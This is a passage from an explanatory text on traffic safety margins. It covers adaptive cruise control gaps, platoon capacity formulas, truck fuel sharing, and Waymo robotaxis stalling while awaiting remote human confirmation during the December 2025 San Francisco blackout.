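These figures assume that every car drives the smoother path and that its controller knows in advance how the traffic ahead will move, so it is surprising that a trial with one controlled car in twenty did as well or slightly better. The two estimates used different emission models and different days, and the trial did not limit the gap in the same way. Even so, the comparison is a reason to treat 12% to 16% as provisional.

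### Cut-ins and the owner's share of the benefit

A smoothing car needs enough empty road to keep rolling while the traffic ahead stands still. If that traffic stops for 20 seconds while the car continues at 5 metres per second, the car needs 100 metres. Ji and colleagues cite a simulation study in which the gap reached 320 metres, and they say gaps that large are often impractical. Even the 160 metres they allow would hold about a dozen cars at the spacing of the ring-road experiment.

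Other drivers may cut into these gaps. They already cut in front of cars using ordinary adaptive cruise control on its shortest setting, and earlier field experiments with smoothing cars recorded both cut-ins and tailgating by impatient drivers behind. A driver who moves into the gap uses up the room meant to absorb the wave. If the smoothing car then brakes to restore its distance, it sends a new slowdown back along the lane. Stern and colleagues note that the space the other driver leaves behind may help calm the next lane, but they also expect large gaps to provoke more lane changes and weaken the strategy.

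The smoothing car's owner loses little time. Each car that cuts in and stays delays the smoothing car by about one headway, or 2 seconds, so ten of them delay it by about 20 seconds. The owner also saves fuel because the car brakes less. But if the smoothing car and 20 cars behind it all save the same amount, the owner receives less than 5% of the total savings.

Smoothing can even raise the owner's fuel bill. *Learn2Drive* (2025) simulates an automated car with three followers and varies how much weight its controller gives to their interests. As the weight increases, the followers gain speed and the automated car uses more energy. An intermediate weight gives the best balance, and beyond it the followers gain little more.

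Carmakers therefore have little commercial reason to build in the longer gap. Shi and Li suggest that carmakers choose short gaps because buyers like them, partly since other drivers cut into long ones. A buyer can feel the length of the gap on a test drive but not the instability, which appears only after a slowdown has passed through several more cars. This would explain why carmakers sell unstable systems although engineers know how to design stable ones, but Shi and Li infer the motive from the cars' behaviour and offer no evidence from the companies.

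Fuel-economy rules don't correct the incentive. According to Assanis, Mersky and colleagues (2023), the official test procedures cannot detect savings that come from how a car responds to its surroundings. Manufacturers can apply for separate credit, but the process is laborious and the outcome uncertain. To reward most of what a smoothing car does, the credit would also have to include fuel saved in other people's cars.

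The incentives here resemble those at the stop sign more than those of the stalled robotaxi. The wide gap helps other people while the owner puts up with other cars cutting in, so an owner who shortens the gap is defecting.

### When a longer gap helps overall

A gap that a car opens for a stop-and-go wave and then closes need not reduce road capacity. In the paths that Ji and colleagues calculated, each car moves slowly and steadily instead of stopping and then accelerating. It still reaches the end of the road section at the same time as before, so the cars behind it need not lose any time either.

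A permanent gap of the same size would reduce the capacity of a full road. If 5% of cars always kept an extra 160 metres at 105 km/h, the average headway would rise from about 1.76 to 2.03 seconds, and the lane's capacity would fall from 2,050 to about 1,770 vehicles an hour. If 2,000 cars arrived during a rush hour, about 230 of them would still be queuing at the end of it, whether or not any waves formed.

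If every car keeps a longer gap, the amount of traffic held up again depends on how full the road is. A lane of the stable saloons, with their 2.5-second gaps, could carry 1,000 vehicles an hour without delay, but if 1,800 arrived each hour, it would not have room for 570 of them. Unfortunately, waves form mainly in dense traffic, so uniformly long gaps hold up the most vehicles when smoothing is most needed.

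Damping also does not guarantee that traffic keeps moving at a junction. Kerner (2020), in *Effect of Autonomous Driving on Traffic Breakdown in Mixed Traffic Flow*, simulated cars with string-stable adaptive cruise control on a single lane with a slip road. For a wide range of settings, these cars reduced capacity and made a breakdown into congestion more likely, because their speed adjustments near the junction disturbed the flow. He proposes a controller that does not adjust the gap while it is within a certain range. The simulations rest on Kerner's own theory of traffic, which he presents as incompatible with the standard ones, so other models may not reproduce the result.

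A wide margin therefore helps most when a small number of cars open their gaps only when a wave is coming. *Optimal Control of ODE Car-Following Models* (2025) simulates a line of 20 vehicles and raises the number of smoothing cars from one to five. Each added smoothing car reduces fuel use, but by less than the one before, so most drivers could keep their usual distance and still get much of the benefit.

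## Platoons of cars and trucks

A car can follow more closely at similar risk if it learns sooner that the car ahead is braking. Cooperative adaptive cruise control (CACC) is adaptive cruise control that also receives data by radio from vehicles ahead. A platoon is a string of vehicles that drive close together under coordinated automatic control. Platoons could fit far more traffic into a lane, but a member that keeps a long gap wastes much more of the lane's capacity than it would in ordinary traffic.

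### How a radio message shortens the gap

When the driver ahead brakes, a car on ordinary adaptive cruise control can't detect it until the car ahead has slowed enough to change the distance between them. Its radar or laser readings are also noisy, so the software has to smooth them before acting, which adds delay. With a radio link, the car ahead transmits the position of its brake and throttle pedals. The following car uses this to work out how hard the car ahead is braking, and starts to brake almost at once.

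Nowakowski, Shladover and colleagues (2010), in *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control*, added such a link to a pair of Infiniti cars in California. The laser sensor's reading of relative speed lagged about half a second behind the radio's. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), a car covers 15 metres in that time. If both cars brake equally hard, a follower without the lag can therefore drive 15 metres closer and still stop with the same distance to spare. The cars' original cruise control offered gaps of 1.1 to 2.2 seconds and the new system 0.6 to 1.1 seconds, so the shortest setting fell by half a second, about the length of the lag.

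The radio link also helps with string stability. In a track test with three cars, a human driver in the first repeatedly braked and accelerated hard. The second car, on ordinary adaptive cruise control, responded late and its gap varied widely. The third used CACC and tracked the second much more closely.

A radio link can't make up for weaker brakes. From 30 metres per second, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² stops in 56 metres, while one that brakes at 6 m/s² needs 75. If the second car followed the first at a gap of 0.6 seconds, or 18 metres, it would hit the first even if both began to brake at the same instant.

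Experiments with drivers are moderately reassuring. The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) found a lower crash probability with a full CACC system than in its other test groups. In an FHWA driving-simulator study, drivers' preferred following gap did not significantly affect whether they avoided a collision. Those who followed more closely tended to intervene faster, which may have offset the shorter distance.

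### The gaps that 16 drivers chose

Nowakowski and colleagues lent their cars to eight men and eight women from the general public. Each drove to work with ordinary adaptive cruise control for about nine days, then made up to four commuting trips with CACC. With CACC, eight drivers used the 0.6-second gap most, seven used 0.7 seconds and one used 1.1. The average setting was 0.71 seconds, compared with 1.54 on ordinary adaptive cruise control. Two drivers who had mostly used the longest gap of 2.2 seconds switched to 0.7.

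Part of this difference comes from the design, because the CACC system had no setting above 1.1 seconds. But it returned to 1.1 whenever a driver switched it on, so those who used 0.6 or 0.7 had to shorten the gap themselves. A researcher also rode in the car, and the system worked only behind one car that a colleague drove. Nowakowski and colleagues suggest that some drivers may have kept close to stop others from cutting in. The results show that most people will accept very short gaps for a few accompanied trips, but they don't show what people would choose when driving alone after a near miss.

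### One cautious car in ten

The capacity of a lane full of platoons is the number of cars in each platoon, divided by the time it takes that platoon and the space in front of it to pass:

capacity = n × v / (n × L + (n − 1) × g + G)

Here n is the number of cars in a platoon, v their speed, L the length of a car, g the gap between cars in a platoon and G the gap between platoons. With ten 5-metre cars per platoon travelling at 30 metres per second, 18 metres between cars and 60 metres between platoons, each platoon and the gap behind it take up 272 metres of lane. Capacity is then about 3,970 vehicles an hour.

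Suppose one member keeps a gap of 45 metres, or 1.5 seconds, which is close to the average that the California drivers chose without the radio link. The platoon grows by 27 metres, and this one cautious car in ten reduces the lane's capacity by 9%, to about 3,610. In the earlier example of human traffic at 105 km/h, one car in ten on a long cruise-control setting reduced capacity by only about 2%. The loss is larger here because the extra gap is about twice as long and each car normally needs only about half as much time to pass.

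The gap G between platoons is itself a safety margin. A platoon's first car has no radio link to the vehicle ahead, and the gap gives the whole group a chance to stop if the platoon in front crashes. Sixty metres is barely enough. A car braking at 8 m/s² needs 56 metres to stop, which leaves about a tenth of a second to react if the crashed vehicle ahead stops instantly.

Longer platoons spread this margin over more cars. With the same gaps, capacity is about 3,440 for platoons of five and 4,300 for platoons of twenty, although a single crash could involve more cars. Halving G to 30 metres would raise the capacity of ten-car platoons to about 4,460. A leader that did this alone would be defecting, because it would gain its platoon one second while exposing the people in both platoons to a larger pile-up.

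### Simulated motorways

Heaslip, Goodall and colleagues simulated motorways for Virginia's transport department in *Assessment of Capacity Changes Due to Automated Vehicles on Interstate Corridors* (2020). In their standard settings, cars kept a gap of 1.07 seconds with ordinary adaptive cruise control and 0.65 seconds with cooperative adaptive cruise control (CACC), in platoons of up to five.

| Traffic | Capacity on open road (vehicles per hour per lane) | Capacity at a forced merge |
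|---|---|---|
| All human drivers | 2,286 | 1,753 |
| All adaptive cruise control | 2,942 | 2,602 |
| All CACC | 4,373 | 2,802 |

Heaslip and colleagues summarise the open-road gains as 28% and 92%. The merge carried only 8% more traffic with CACC than with ordinary adaptive cruise control, because cars in the model don't form platoons there. When one car in five had CACC and people drove the rest, capacity on the open road rose by 8.3%.

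These model results depend heavily on the assumed gaps. The simulation also included a "manufacturer liability" setting, with a 2-second gap and lower speeds, for carmakers that fear being sued over crashes. Heaslip and colleagues put the resulting loss at up to 59.7% compared with human traffic, which looks too high. At the simulated speed of about 36 mph, a 2-second gap allows around 1,580 cars an hour, 31% below the human figure. A loss near 60% would make more sense as a comparison with CACC on its standard settings.

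In a model of Interstate 95 near Richmond, throughput at the current level of traffic was 5% to 6% lower with platoons than with human drivers, because cars changed lanes to join platoons and disturbed the flow where traffic was already weaving between entrances and exits. Heaslip and colleagues suspect that real systems would avoid this. When they doubled the traffic in the model, the busier southbound side carried 16% to 27% more vehicles with CACC than with human drivers.

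### Where the connected cars are in the lane

Because cars with CACC follow closely only behind other connected cars, capacity also depends on the order of the cars. In *Unveiling traffic capacity in the mixed HV and CAV environment*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measure this order with a clustering intensity E, the share of connected cars that travel next to another connected car in a given direction along the lane. E equals the share of connected cars in the traffic if the order is random, and 1 if all the connected cars travel together.

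Their formula averages the headways of all the pairs of neighbouring cars. They supply three sets of headways, all with 2 seconds between human drivers. In the moderate set, a connected car follows another in its platoon at 1 second, starts a new platoon behind a full one at 1.5, and keeps 2 seconds behind a human driver. The optimistic set has shorter headways, and the over-cautious one has headways of 2.2 to 2.8 seconds wherever a connected car is involved. With half the cars connected and at most five to a platoon, the formula gives these capacities in vehicles per hour:

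| Order of cars | Optimistic | Moderate | Over-cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating with human drivers | 2,118 | 1,800 | 1,385 |
| Random | 2,320 | 2,052 | 1,530 |
| All connected cars together | 2,535 | 2,323 | 1,690 |

A lane of human drivers would carry 1,800 vehicles an hour. On the moderate settings, connected cars don't change that capacity if they alternate with human drivers, but they raise it by 29% if they travel together. On the over-cautious settings, they reduce capacity in any order, though by less if they travel together.

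Clustering the connected cars replaces two mixed pairs with one pair of human drivers and one pair of connected cars. This raises capacity only if the two new headways add up to less than the two mixed ones. In another optimistic set of headways, for platoons of unlimited length, the mixed headways are 1.2 and 1.0 seconds, a total of 2.2. The new headways are 2.0 and 0.8, a total of 2.8, so spreading the connected cars out is better.

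Li, Zhu and colleagues warn that ignoring the limit on platoon size can overstate the highest possible capacity by up to 29.1%, but their comparison changes the mixed headways as well as the limit. If both calculations use the headways from the limited case, removing the limit raises the highest capacity by only about 1.4% when half the cars are connected. The assumed behaviour between connected cars and human drivers therefore affects capacity much more than limiting platoons to five vehicles.

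### Why provably safe cars may carry less traffic

Automated cars may also reduce road capacity if engineers require proof that they cannot hit the car ahead. Liu, Ma and Kumar (2015) argue in *Towards Provably Safe Mixed Transportation Systems with Human-driven and Automated Vehicles* that human drivers may move more traffic than such cars because they "dangerously trade off safety for throughput" by following too closely.

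The argument rests on a worst-case assumption about braking. A proof has to cover the case in which the car ahead brakes as hard as it can, at any moment and without warning. Human drivers bet that this won't happen, and they are nearly always right. Heaslip and colleagues describe work by Le Vine and colleagues that calculates the shortest headway at which the following car can still stop:

headway = t + (v / 2) × (1/a₂ − 1/a₁) + L/v

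Here t is the follower's reaction time, v the speed of both cars, a₁ the hardest braking of the car ahead, a₂ the hardest braking of the follower and L the length of the car ahead. At 65 mph, with a reaction time of 0.4 seconds except where the table says otherwise, the results are:

| Assumption | a₁ (m/s²) | a₂ (m/s²) | Headway (seconds) | Capacity (vehicles per hour) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard case | 8.6 | 5.0 | 1.8 | 2,000 |
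| Car ahead has very strong brakes | 12.7 | 5.0 | 2.4 | 1,500 |
| Follower must also stop for debris | stops instantly | 8.6 | 2.3 | 1,565 |
| Radio link removes reaction time | 8.6 | 5.0 | 1.4 | 2,570 |
| Both cars brake equally hard | equal | equal | 0.6 | 6,000 |

US engineers usually assume that a motorway lane can carry 2,250 to 2,400 cars an hour in ideal conditions, so the standard case supports Liu and colleagues. Recordings of a California motorway also support their view of human drivers. Depending on the assumed reaction time, drivers spent between 1.5% and 49% of the time following too closely to meet Le Vine and colleagues' requirements.

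But in the table, removing the reaction time saves 0.4 seconds, while knowing that both cars brake equally hard saves 1.2. A radio message reporting how hard a car can brake might therefore be more useful than one reporting when it brakes, if the following car could rely on it.

Liu and colleagues propose platoons as the remedy. If two automated cars travel at the same speed and have the same maximum braking, their rule requires only a small fixed distance between them, however fast they go. A human driver behind the platoon complicates this, because that driver expects the car ahead to brake no harder than a human-driven car would. Every member of the platoon must therefore limit its braking to match. Suppose that limit is 5 m/s², while an automated vehicle ahead of the platoon can brake at 8 m/s². At 30 metres per second, the platoon's leader then needs about 34 metres more than if it could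 also brake at 8 m/s². The extra distance lets the platoon brake gently enough that the driver behind does not run into it.

### Who gains from a short gap

The owner of a car gains little from a short gap, because following at 0.6 seconds instead of 1.5 gets the car to its destination less than a second earlier. Most of the benefit goes to the drivers queueing behind. The California drivers generally liked the system but showed no sign that they would pay more for a car that had it. The radio is even harder to sell, since a car that transmits its braking helps the car behind and gets nothing in return unless the car ahead transmits too.

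Close following also shifts crash risk onto the members of the platoon. Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 m/s and start braking at the same moment, the one ahead at 8 m/s² and the follower at only 5 m/s². If the gap was 5 metres, they collide with a speed difference of about 20 km/h. If it was 18 metres, the speed difference grows for longer before impact and reaches 37 km/h. At 45 metres, they don't collide. Dropping back a little may therefore make a crash worse, which gives a cautious member a reason to drop back a long way or leave the platoon.

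Short gaps can also hurt drivers outside the platoon. At 65 mph, a gap of 0.6 seconds is about 57 feet. A 20-foot car that merges into it has less than 18.5 feet to spare at either end, according to *Preferred Following Distance and Performance in an Emergency Event*. A driver who needs to reach an exit may not dare to merge. If a driver does merge, the California system drops its radio link and returns to ordinary adaptive cruise control, which needs a longer gap. A platoon member that leaves more room may slow the lane, but it makes merging easier.

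### Sharing the fuel savings between trucks

Trucks have a stronger reason to form platoons, because close following reduces air resistance. Followers save more fuel than the leader, since they drive through air the leader has already set in motion. The leader gains only from the smoother flow behind its trailer. If nobody compensates the leader, each operator would therefore prefer to wait for a truck it can follow.

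The followers can solve this by paying the leader. Suppose the leader saves 4 litres on a trip and each of two followers saves 10. If each follower pays the leader the price of 2 litres, each truck ends up 8 litres better off. Two trucks on their own would gain only 7 litres each if they split the savings equally, so no pair has a reason to leave the third behind. Trucks could also take turns in front, although every change of position opens gaps and disturbs the traffic. A company that owns all the trucks needs neither arrangement.

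None of these schemes covers the whole cost of the gap. A follower that drops back loses some of its own fuel saving, which discourages it from doing so without good reason. But it will still weigh that saving only against its own crash risk, not the delay to the drivers behind. A fair payment would also need to reflect the risk to the leader, which a follower with weak brakes may hit from behind.

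Heaslip and colleagues mention a 2017 public demonstration of a truck platoon in Virginia, with gaps of 0.6 seconds at 55 mph, or about 15 metres. Caltrans, California's transport department, describes tests of CACC on three heavy Volvo trucks. The tests covered energy use and the response when another driver cuts in. Truck platoons had usually kept the same distance at every speed, but these trucks kept a fixed time gap, so the distance between them grew as they went faster.

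Virginia requires a following distance that is "reasonable and prudent", and a 2018 legal review concluded that a standard like this could arguably allow close platoons if the technology makes them safe. The review also noted that such rules apply to the "driver", so a truck without a human driver might not have to keep any particular distance.

Connected platoons were not yet part of ordinary traffic in March 2026. That month, Li, Zhu and colleagues described roads shared by human drivers and connected automated vehicles as "yet-to-be-realized", and wrote that neither researchers nor the industry had agreed on safe headways.

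## Waymo's confirmation checks in the San Francisco blackout

An agent can also keep a safety margin by stopping to ask for advice. When a Waymo robotaxi is unsure whether to cross a junction, it may wait and send a confirmation check, a request for a remote human to confirm its plan. Someone usually answers promptly, so the drivers behind lose little time. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out so many traffic lights that Waymo's staff could not keep up with the requests. Some cars waited at junctions for an answer and held up the traffic behind them.

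### The evening of 20 December 2025

A substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of Pacific Gas and Electric's local customers, Fortune reported. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the outage, according to *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post Waymo published three days later. The cars occasionally send a request for confirmation before crossing, and these requests rose sharply during the outage.

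Waymo says it introduced the checks "out of an abundance of caution" during its early deployment. Its lawyer told the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses robotaxi services, that the system was designed to err on the side of requesting confirmation and that this design had worked in smaller outages (CPUC, *Prehearing Conference* transcript, 2026).

Most of the times below come from two later filings to the commission, Waymo's (2026) and the *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026).

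| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About noon | The first traffic lights go dark |
| 2:20 pm | The first fire crew to reach the substation finds a Waymo car blocking traffic |
| About 3 pm | Waymo starts returning cars to the depot because its own facilities have lost power; emergency dispatchers start calling its hotline |
| About 5 pm | Confirmation requests climb well above their usual number, and answers slow down |
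| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 6 to 8 pm | The city receives more reports of robotaxi incidents than at any other time that day |
| Next afternoon | Waymo resumes service, except where the power is still out |

Waymo told the commission that its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals in the first hours. But one of the cars was in the firefighters' way at 2:20, and dispatchers were calling the hotline about two hours before requests surged.

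Suspending the service did not clear the streets at once, because the cars still had to cross dark junctions to park or return to a depot. On 2 March 2026, the city's Board of Supervisors held a hearing on the blackout. The Voice of San Francisco reported that Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's incident response, said at the hearing that the company had not immediately cancelled trips in progress because it wanted riders to reach their destinations safely.

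### What the stoppages cost other people

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and had 1,593 stoppages, an average of about two per car. The CPUC defines a stoppage as a stop of at least two minutes in which the car cannot proceed without outside help, so the stoppages total at least 53 hours. Some accounts confuse the number of stoppages with the number of cars. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) refers to more than 1,500 confused robotaxis, and SFCTA, the county transportation authority, refers to over 1,500 stalled ones.

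Waymo says the total number of stops may include cars that were waiting in ordinary congestion or behind another stationary vehicle, and that only an expert review of each case could show whether the car needed help. In over 96% of the stoppages, the car drove on by itself. In the rest, someone had to retrieve it. SFCTA counts at least 63 retrievals. Waymo told KQED that its own roadside staff or tow trucks retrieved 62 cars and that first responders moved two more, but the city's records show at least four incidents in which first responders moved cars.

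SFMTA identified 42 incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, a stationary Waymo car blocked public transport, and one vehicle run by Muni, the city's transit service, was 41 minutes late. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's first-responder hotline 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The mayor eventually contacted the company himself.

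A stopped Waymo car also delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Staff first called the hotline about it at 5:28 pm and were still asking when help would arrive at 5:55. Another car blocked a fire crew on its way to a fire near Grant Avenue. A dispatcher was still on hold 21 minutes after the city first told robotaxi companies to avoid the area. SFMTA does not report whether either delay led to an injury.

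The outage itself was probably the main cause of the gridlock. Waymo has an obvious interest in blaming it, but the city's figures also support this explanation. Emergency calls rose by about 40% that day, to 3,978, and the large majority did not involve robotaxis. Dark signals slow human drivers too, and police had to direct traffic by hand at some junctions. The robotaxis made the jam worse, but nobody has measured by how much. SFMTA writes that the effects of the outage are hard to separate from those of the stranded cars, and that its staff were too busy to record every incident.

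Waymo has the data that would help most. In January, its lawyer told the CPUC that even the number of stoppages was a trade secret, because it could reveal how heavily the company uses its fleet. Waymo published the number three weeks later, but not how long the stops lasted or where they happened. About 1,500 stops would be a nuisance if each lasted two or three minutes, but could paralyse part of a city if each lasted half an hour. At the March hearing, the company's representatives again declined to say how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic, or when the company would have more staff to respond.

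### How a queue for human help builds up

Invented numbers can illustrate how the overload happens. Suppose the remote staff can answer 600 requests an hour, and 800 cars each meet 20 dark signals an hour. That makes 16,000 encounters an hour, far more than on the real day. If 2% of encounters trigger a request, 320 requests arrive each hour and nobody waits long. If 4% do, 640 arrive, 40 more than the staff can answer. After three hours, 120 cars are waiting, each for about 12 minutes.

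More generally, if λ requests arrive per hour and the staff can answer only μ, the wait after t hours of overload is

wait = (λ − μ) × t / μ

In this example, the queue keeps growing once the request rate exceeds 3.75%. Waymo's rate could rise from 1% to 2% without anyone noticing. The real system also kept up for hours before falling behind. Chinmay Jain, Waymo's director of product for driving behaviour, told the hearing that the scale of the blackout, combined with a "cautious approach" to dark signals, had caused the problem as the outage continued into the evening.

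Drivers stuck behind a waiting car can lose far more time than Waymo saves in staff time. If a car waits 12 minutes for an operator's answer, and traffic arrives behind it at 300 vehicles an hour and can't get past, the wait delays 60 drivers by an average of six minutes each, or six hours in total. Answering the car might have taken the operator a minute.

The simple calculation overstates the queue because a waiting car meets no new signals, so it sends no new requests. With that correction, about 45 cars would be waiting after three hours, each for less than five minutes. But a junction full of stationary cars is harder to judge remotely. If each answer took 10% longer, the queue would again exceed 100 cars and the wait would be about 12 minutes.

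A support centre with ample staff for ordinary days can still have far too few for a blackout. If requests had independent causes and averaged 320 an hour, they would almost never exceed 400, so enough staff to answer 600 an hour would seem more than sufficient. But a blackout gives every car in the area the same problem, so many cars can request help at once. *Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, 2019) studies how to staff a remote support centre when requests come in large batches, and derives the probability that they exceed its capacity.

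*Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) shows the same gap on a national scale. If each automated vehicle needed help once every 397 hours of driving, as often as Waymo's software disengaged in California in 2018, and each request took five minutes, 19,072 remote operators working in shifts could support a fleet across the United States. If an emergency produced 147,000 requests at once, each operator would face almost eight, even with all the shifts working together.

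Waymo had about 70 remote operators for a national fleet of about 3,000 cars in March 2026, according to KQED, or one for every 43 cars. Tesla told the CPUC that the outage had not interrupted its rides, but each of its cars had a driver who could have taken over without waiting for a remote operator's advice.

### Late suspension or poor design

Philip Koopman, whose work with Widen on blocked streets came up earlier, told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called it an "operational management failure", because Waymo could not help so many robotaxis at once. He thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as the cars began to have trouble. With the invented numbers, if Waymo had suspended service within an hour of the overload, no more than 40 cars would have been waiting at that point.

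Suspending service at the first difficulty also harms others, because it takes away rides when people have few other ways to travel. One resident told Fortune that he had called an Uber to the airport because the outage had closed his train station. But a person without a ride can often find another one, while an ambulance behind a stationary car may have no way past. Koopman's rule is therefore reasonable for a fleet that its operator can't quickly get moving again.

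The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, focuses more on how the system handles requests. He wrote most of his analysis before Waymo had explained the backlog, and he speculated about three possible causes. The wireless network might have failed, which was plausible because Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the outage hit mobile networks. The cars might have rejected all of the remote staff's recommendations. Or Waymo might have lacked a good way to sort and assign requests once there were more than its staff could handle.

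Waymo's account of a backlog fits the last of these, but it also fits a staff shortage. The published figures give some reason to think that staff numbers were not the whole problem. If a quarter of the 7,000 crossings took place in the worst hour and every one triggered a request, each of the 70 operators would receive 25 requests, or one every 2.4 minutes. That sounds manageable if each request is a simple question about a junction. This estimate is rough, because the operators also serve other cities, some of the 70 may have been off duty, and cars stuck in a jam need help with more than dark signals. Waymo could settle this by publishing the number of requests and how long each one took.

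Smith noticed that some robotaxis in the pictures were blocking other robotaxis. To clear such a jam, staff may have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. If an operator approves the second car in a line while the first is still waiting for a response, the second still can't move. By the time the first car moves, the situation may have changed and the second may have to send another request, so staff answer more requests without moving more cars.

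Cars could also share answers. Suppose the dark area has 200 signals, and one confirmation covers every Waymo car that reaches the same signal in the next half hour. The staff would then get at most 400 of these requests an hour, however many cars were on the road. But an answer can go out of date within minutes, for instance if a police officer arrives and starts directing traffic.

### Stopping in place as a fallback

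Smith also criticises what the car does while it waits. An automated car that can't continue its trip is supposed to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable state in which a crash is less likely. The term comes from J3016, a standard from the engineering body SAE that also defines levels of automation. A level 4 system has to reach that state without human help, while a level 3 system can rely on a person to take over. Smith has argued for four years that such a state should have to meet a minimum standard. If a car just pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not, he says, level 3 is arguably the better description.

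The label matters because it affects who has to deal with the car. Pulling over before asking for help would protect the passengers about as well as stopping in the lane, and it would block fewer people. However, a car already in the middle of a junction may have nowhere to pull over.

*When Stopping Fails* (2026) reviews incidents in which the fallback itself caused trouble. In many, first responders had to contact remote assistance or switch off the self-driving system by hand. One proposed remedy is teleoperation, in which a remote operator drives the car with a wheel, pedals and a 360-degree camera view instead of only advising it. That could free a car that can't act on advice. But it would presumably take more of an operator's time per car and depend even more on a fast network connection, so it seems better suited to a few difficult cases than to hundreds of cars at once.

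When remote help fails, the city has to deal with the stranded cars. Smith writes that first responders in San Francisco and Austin are "effectively subsidizing" the development and operation of automated vehicles. If firefighters will move a stranded car, its operator needs fewer retrieval crews. Spare remote staff cost money all year and would be idle on most days, while much of the benefit during a blackout would go to other road users. So an operator that considers only its own costs will hire too few of them.

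Waymo and city officials agreed at the March hearing that the company relied too heavily on first responders to remove its cars. Dispatchers also had trouble with the hotline before the blackout. On 8 June 2025, they called it five times, for a total of 38 minutes, without getting an effective response. A state law now requires operators to connect first responders to a human within 30 seconds.

### What a car gives up when it stops asking

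Waymo has since changed its software and procedures. Staff can mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there treat dark signals as expected and request confirmation less often. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals also triggers an internal alert, which lets the company respond sooner. At the hearing, Waymo also said it had improved its staffing for major incidents, but gave no numbers.

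The amount of protection lost depends on what the human was checking. The car might, for example, fail to see a working light, perhaps because of glare or a truck in the way. It would then stop, treat the junction as a four-way stop and pull out in front of drivers with a green light.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the software mistakes one working signal in 1,000 for a dark one and never misses a signal that really is dark. The chance that a "dark" reading is wrong then depends on how many signals are out:

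| Situation | Signals that are really dark | "Dark" readings that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 0.1% | 50% |
| Regional blackout | 90% | about 0.01% |
| Power mostly restored, region still marked | 5% | about 2% |

On an ordinary day, half of the readings would be wrong, so asking a human makes sense. In the blackout, about one in 9,000 would be wrong, so Waymo's fix removes many requests that were barely worth making. But the fix depends on staff drawing the region correctly and removing the mark promptly when the power returns. If they don't, the error affects every car in the region, whereas an operator's mistake usually affects only one.

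The outage marking is less useful for deciding whether it is safe to go. Other drivers may not treat the dark junction as a four-way stop, a pedestrian may be hard to see under unlit street lamps, or a police officer may be waving cross traffic through. An operator looking at the car's cameras might catch something the software missed. Losing that check could harm pedestrians and other drivers as well as passengers, so the check was not only for Waymo's own benefit.

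Waymo does not report, in its blog post or its filing, how often an operator told a car to wait when it would otherwise have gone. If this almost never happened, the checks delayed many people for very little protection. If it happened once in 100 requests, removing thousands of checks could lead to dozens of crossings that an operator would have stopped, though most of those might still have ended without a crash.

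Some people would accept the delay, such as a passenger quoted by Mijares Torres (2025) who admitted that the stoppage was unpleasant for other drivers but thought it "better safe than sorry". Waymo, however, had its own reasons to cut the checks. Each check takes up staff time and delays a paying customer, so fewer checks let the same staff support more cars. The city's complaints added to the pressure to cut them, and the change also fits the company's wider move towards more assertive driving. The people who might be hurt by a bad crossing have less influence, because nobody knows in advance who they will be.

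### Mass stoppages in 2026

The fix for dark signals did not end mass stoppages. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in the Presidio, a park beside the Golden Gate Bridge, after a fireworks display, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Some ran out of power, and some were stuck so long that they had to be towed. Waymo blamed extreme congestion, and many people nearby reported losing their phone signal. Koopman pointed out that a car without a connection can't get help. Even with a connection, he said, a few dozen remote assistants could not free 100 cars at once.

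Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote to the state that automated vehicles had become "immobilized in travel lanes" and ultimately brought traffic to a standstill (Barmann, 2026, *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*). The robotaxis were again only part of the problem, because the bridge was closed and more people than expected had come into the city, many in their own cars. Uber, which competes with Waymo for riders, sent the city a letter blaming Waymo for several key obstructions.

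Waymo has sometimes acted earlier when it expected disruption. Landymore's *Days After Mass Bricking Event, Waymo Fleet Shuts Down Again* reports that it paused its Bay Area service ahead of a storm days after the blackout. When another storm hit on 18 November 2026, Waymo reduced its fleet in advance and then paused the service at around 11 am, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that several cars still got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams. One of them blocked the junction of Oak and Cole Streets.

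## Waymo's move to more assertive driving

Waymo's cars used to let almost everyone else go first. When other people know that a car will yield, it keeps losing its turn, and the drivers behind it wait too. In 2025, before the blackout, Waymo began making its cars take their turn more often, which shortened some delays but may have shifted some risk onto other people.

### The game of chicken at a crosswalk

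In the game of chicken, two players approach the same space and each can go or yield. Each does best by going while the other yields, and both do worst if they both go. The table below applies the game to a pedestrian and a car at a crosswalk without a signal. The payoffs are invented numbers of seconds lost, and a crash counts as a very large number. The pedestrian's payoff comes first.

| | Car yields | Car goes |
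|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian waits | −2, −2 | −4, 0 |
| Pedestrian goes | 0, −4 | −10,000, −1,000 |

Each player's better choice here depends on what the other does, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma. The pedestrian should go if the car is sure to yield and wait if the car is sure to go. The player who is expected to go gets the better outcome.

If the pedestrian believes there is a chance q that the car won't yield, going loses them 10,000q seconds on average and waiting loses them 2 + 2q, so going is better when q is below about one in 5,000. For two drivers at a merge, a collision might be only as bad as losing 100 seconds each, which raises the threshold to about one in 50. Pedestrians will therefore wait for a human driver who fails to yield once in 1,000 encounters, but other drivers won't, and neither group will wait for a car they know will yield.

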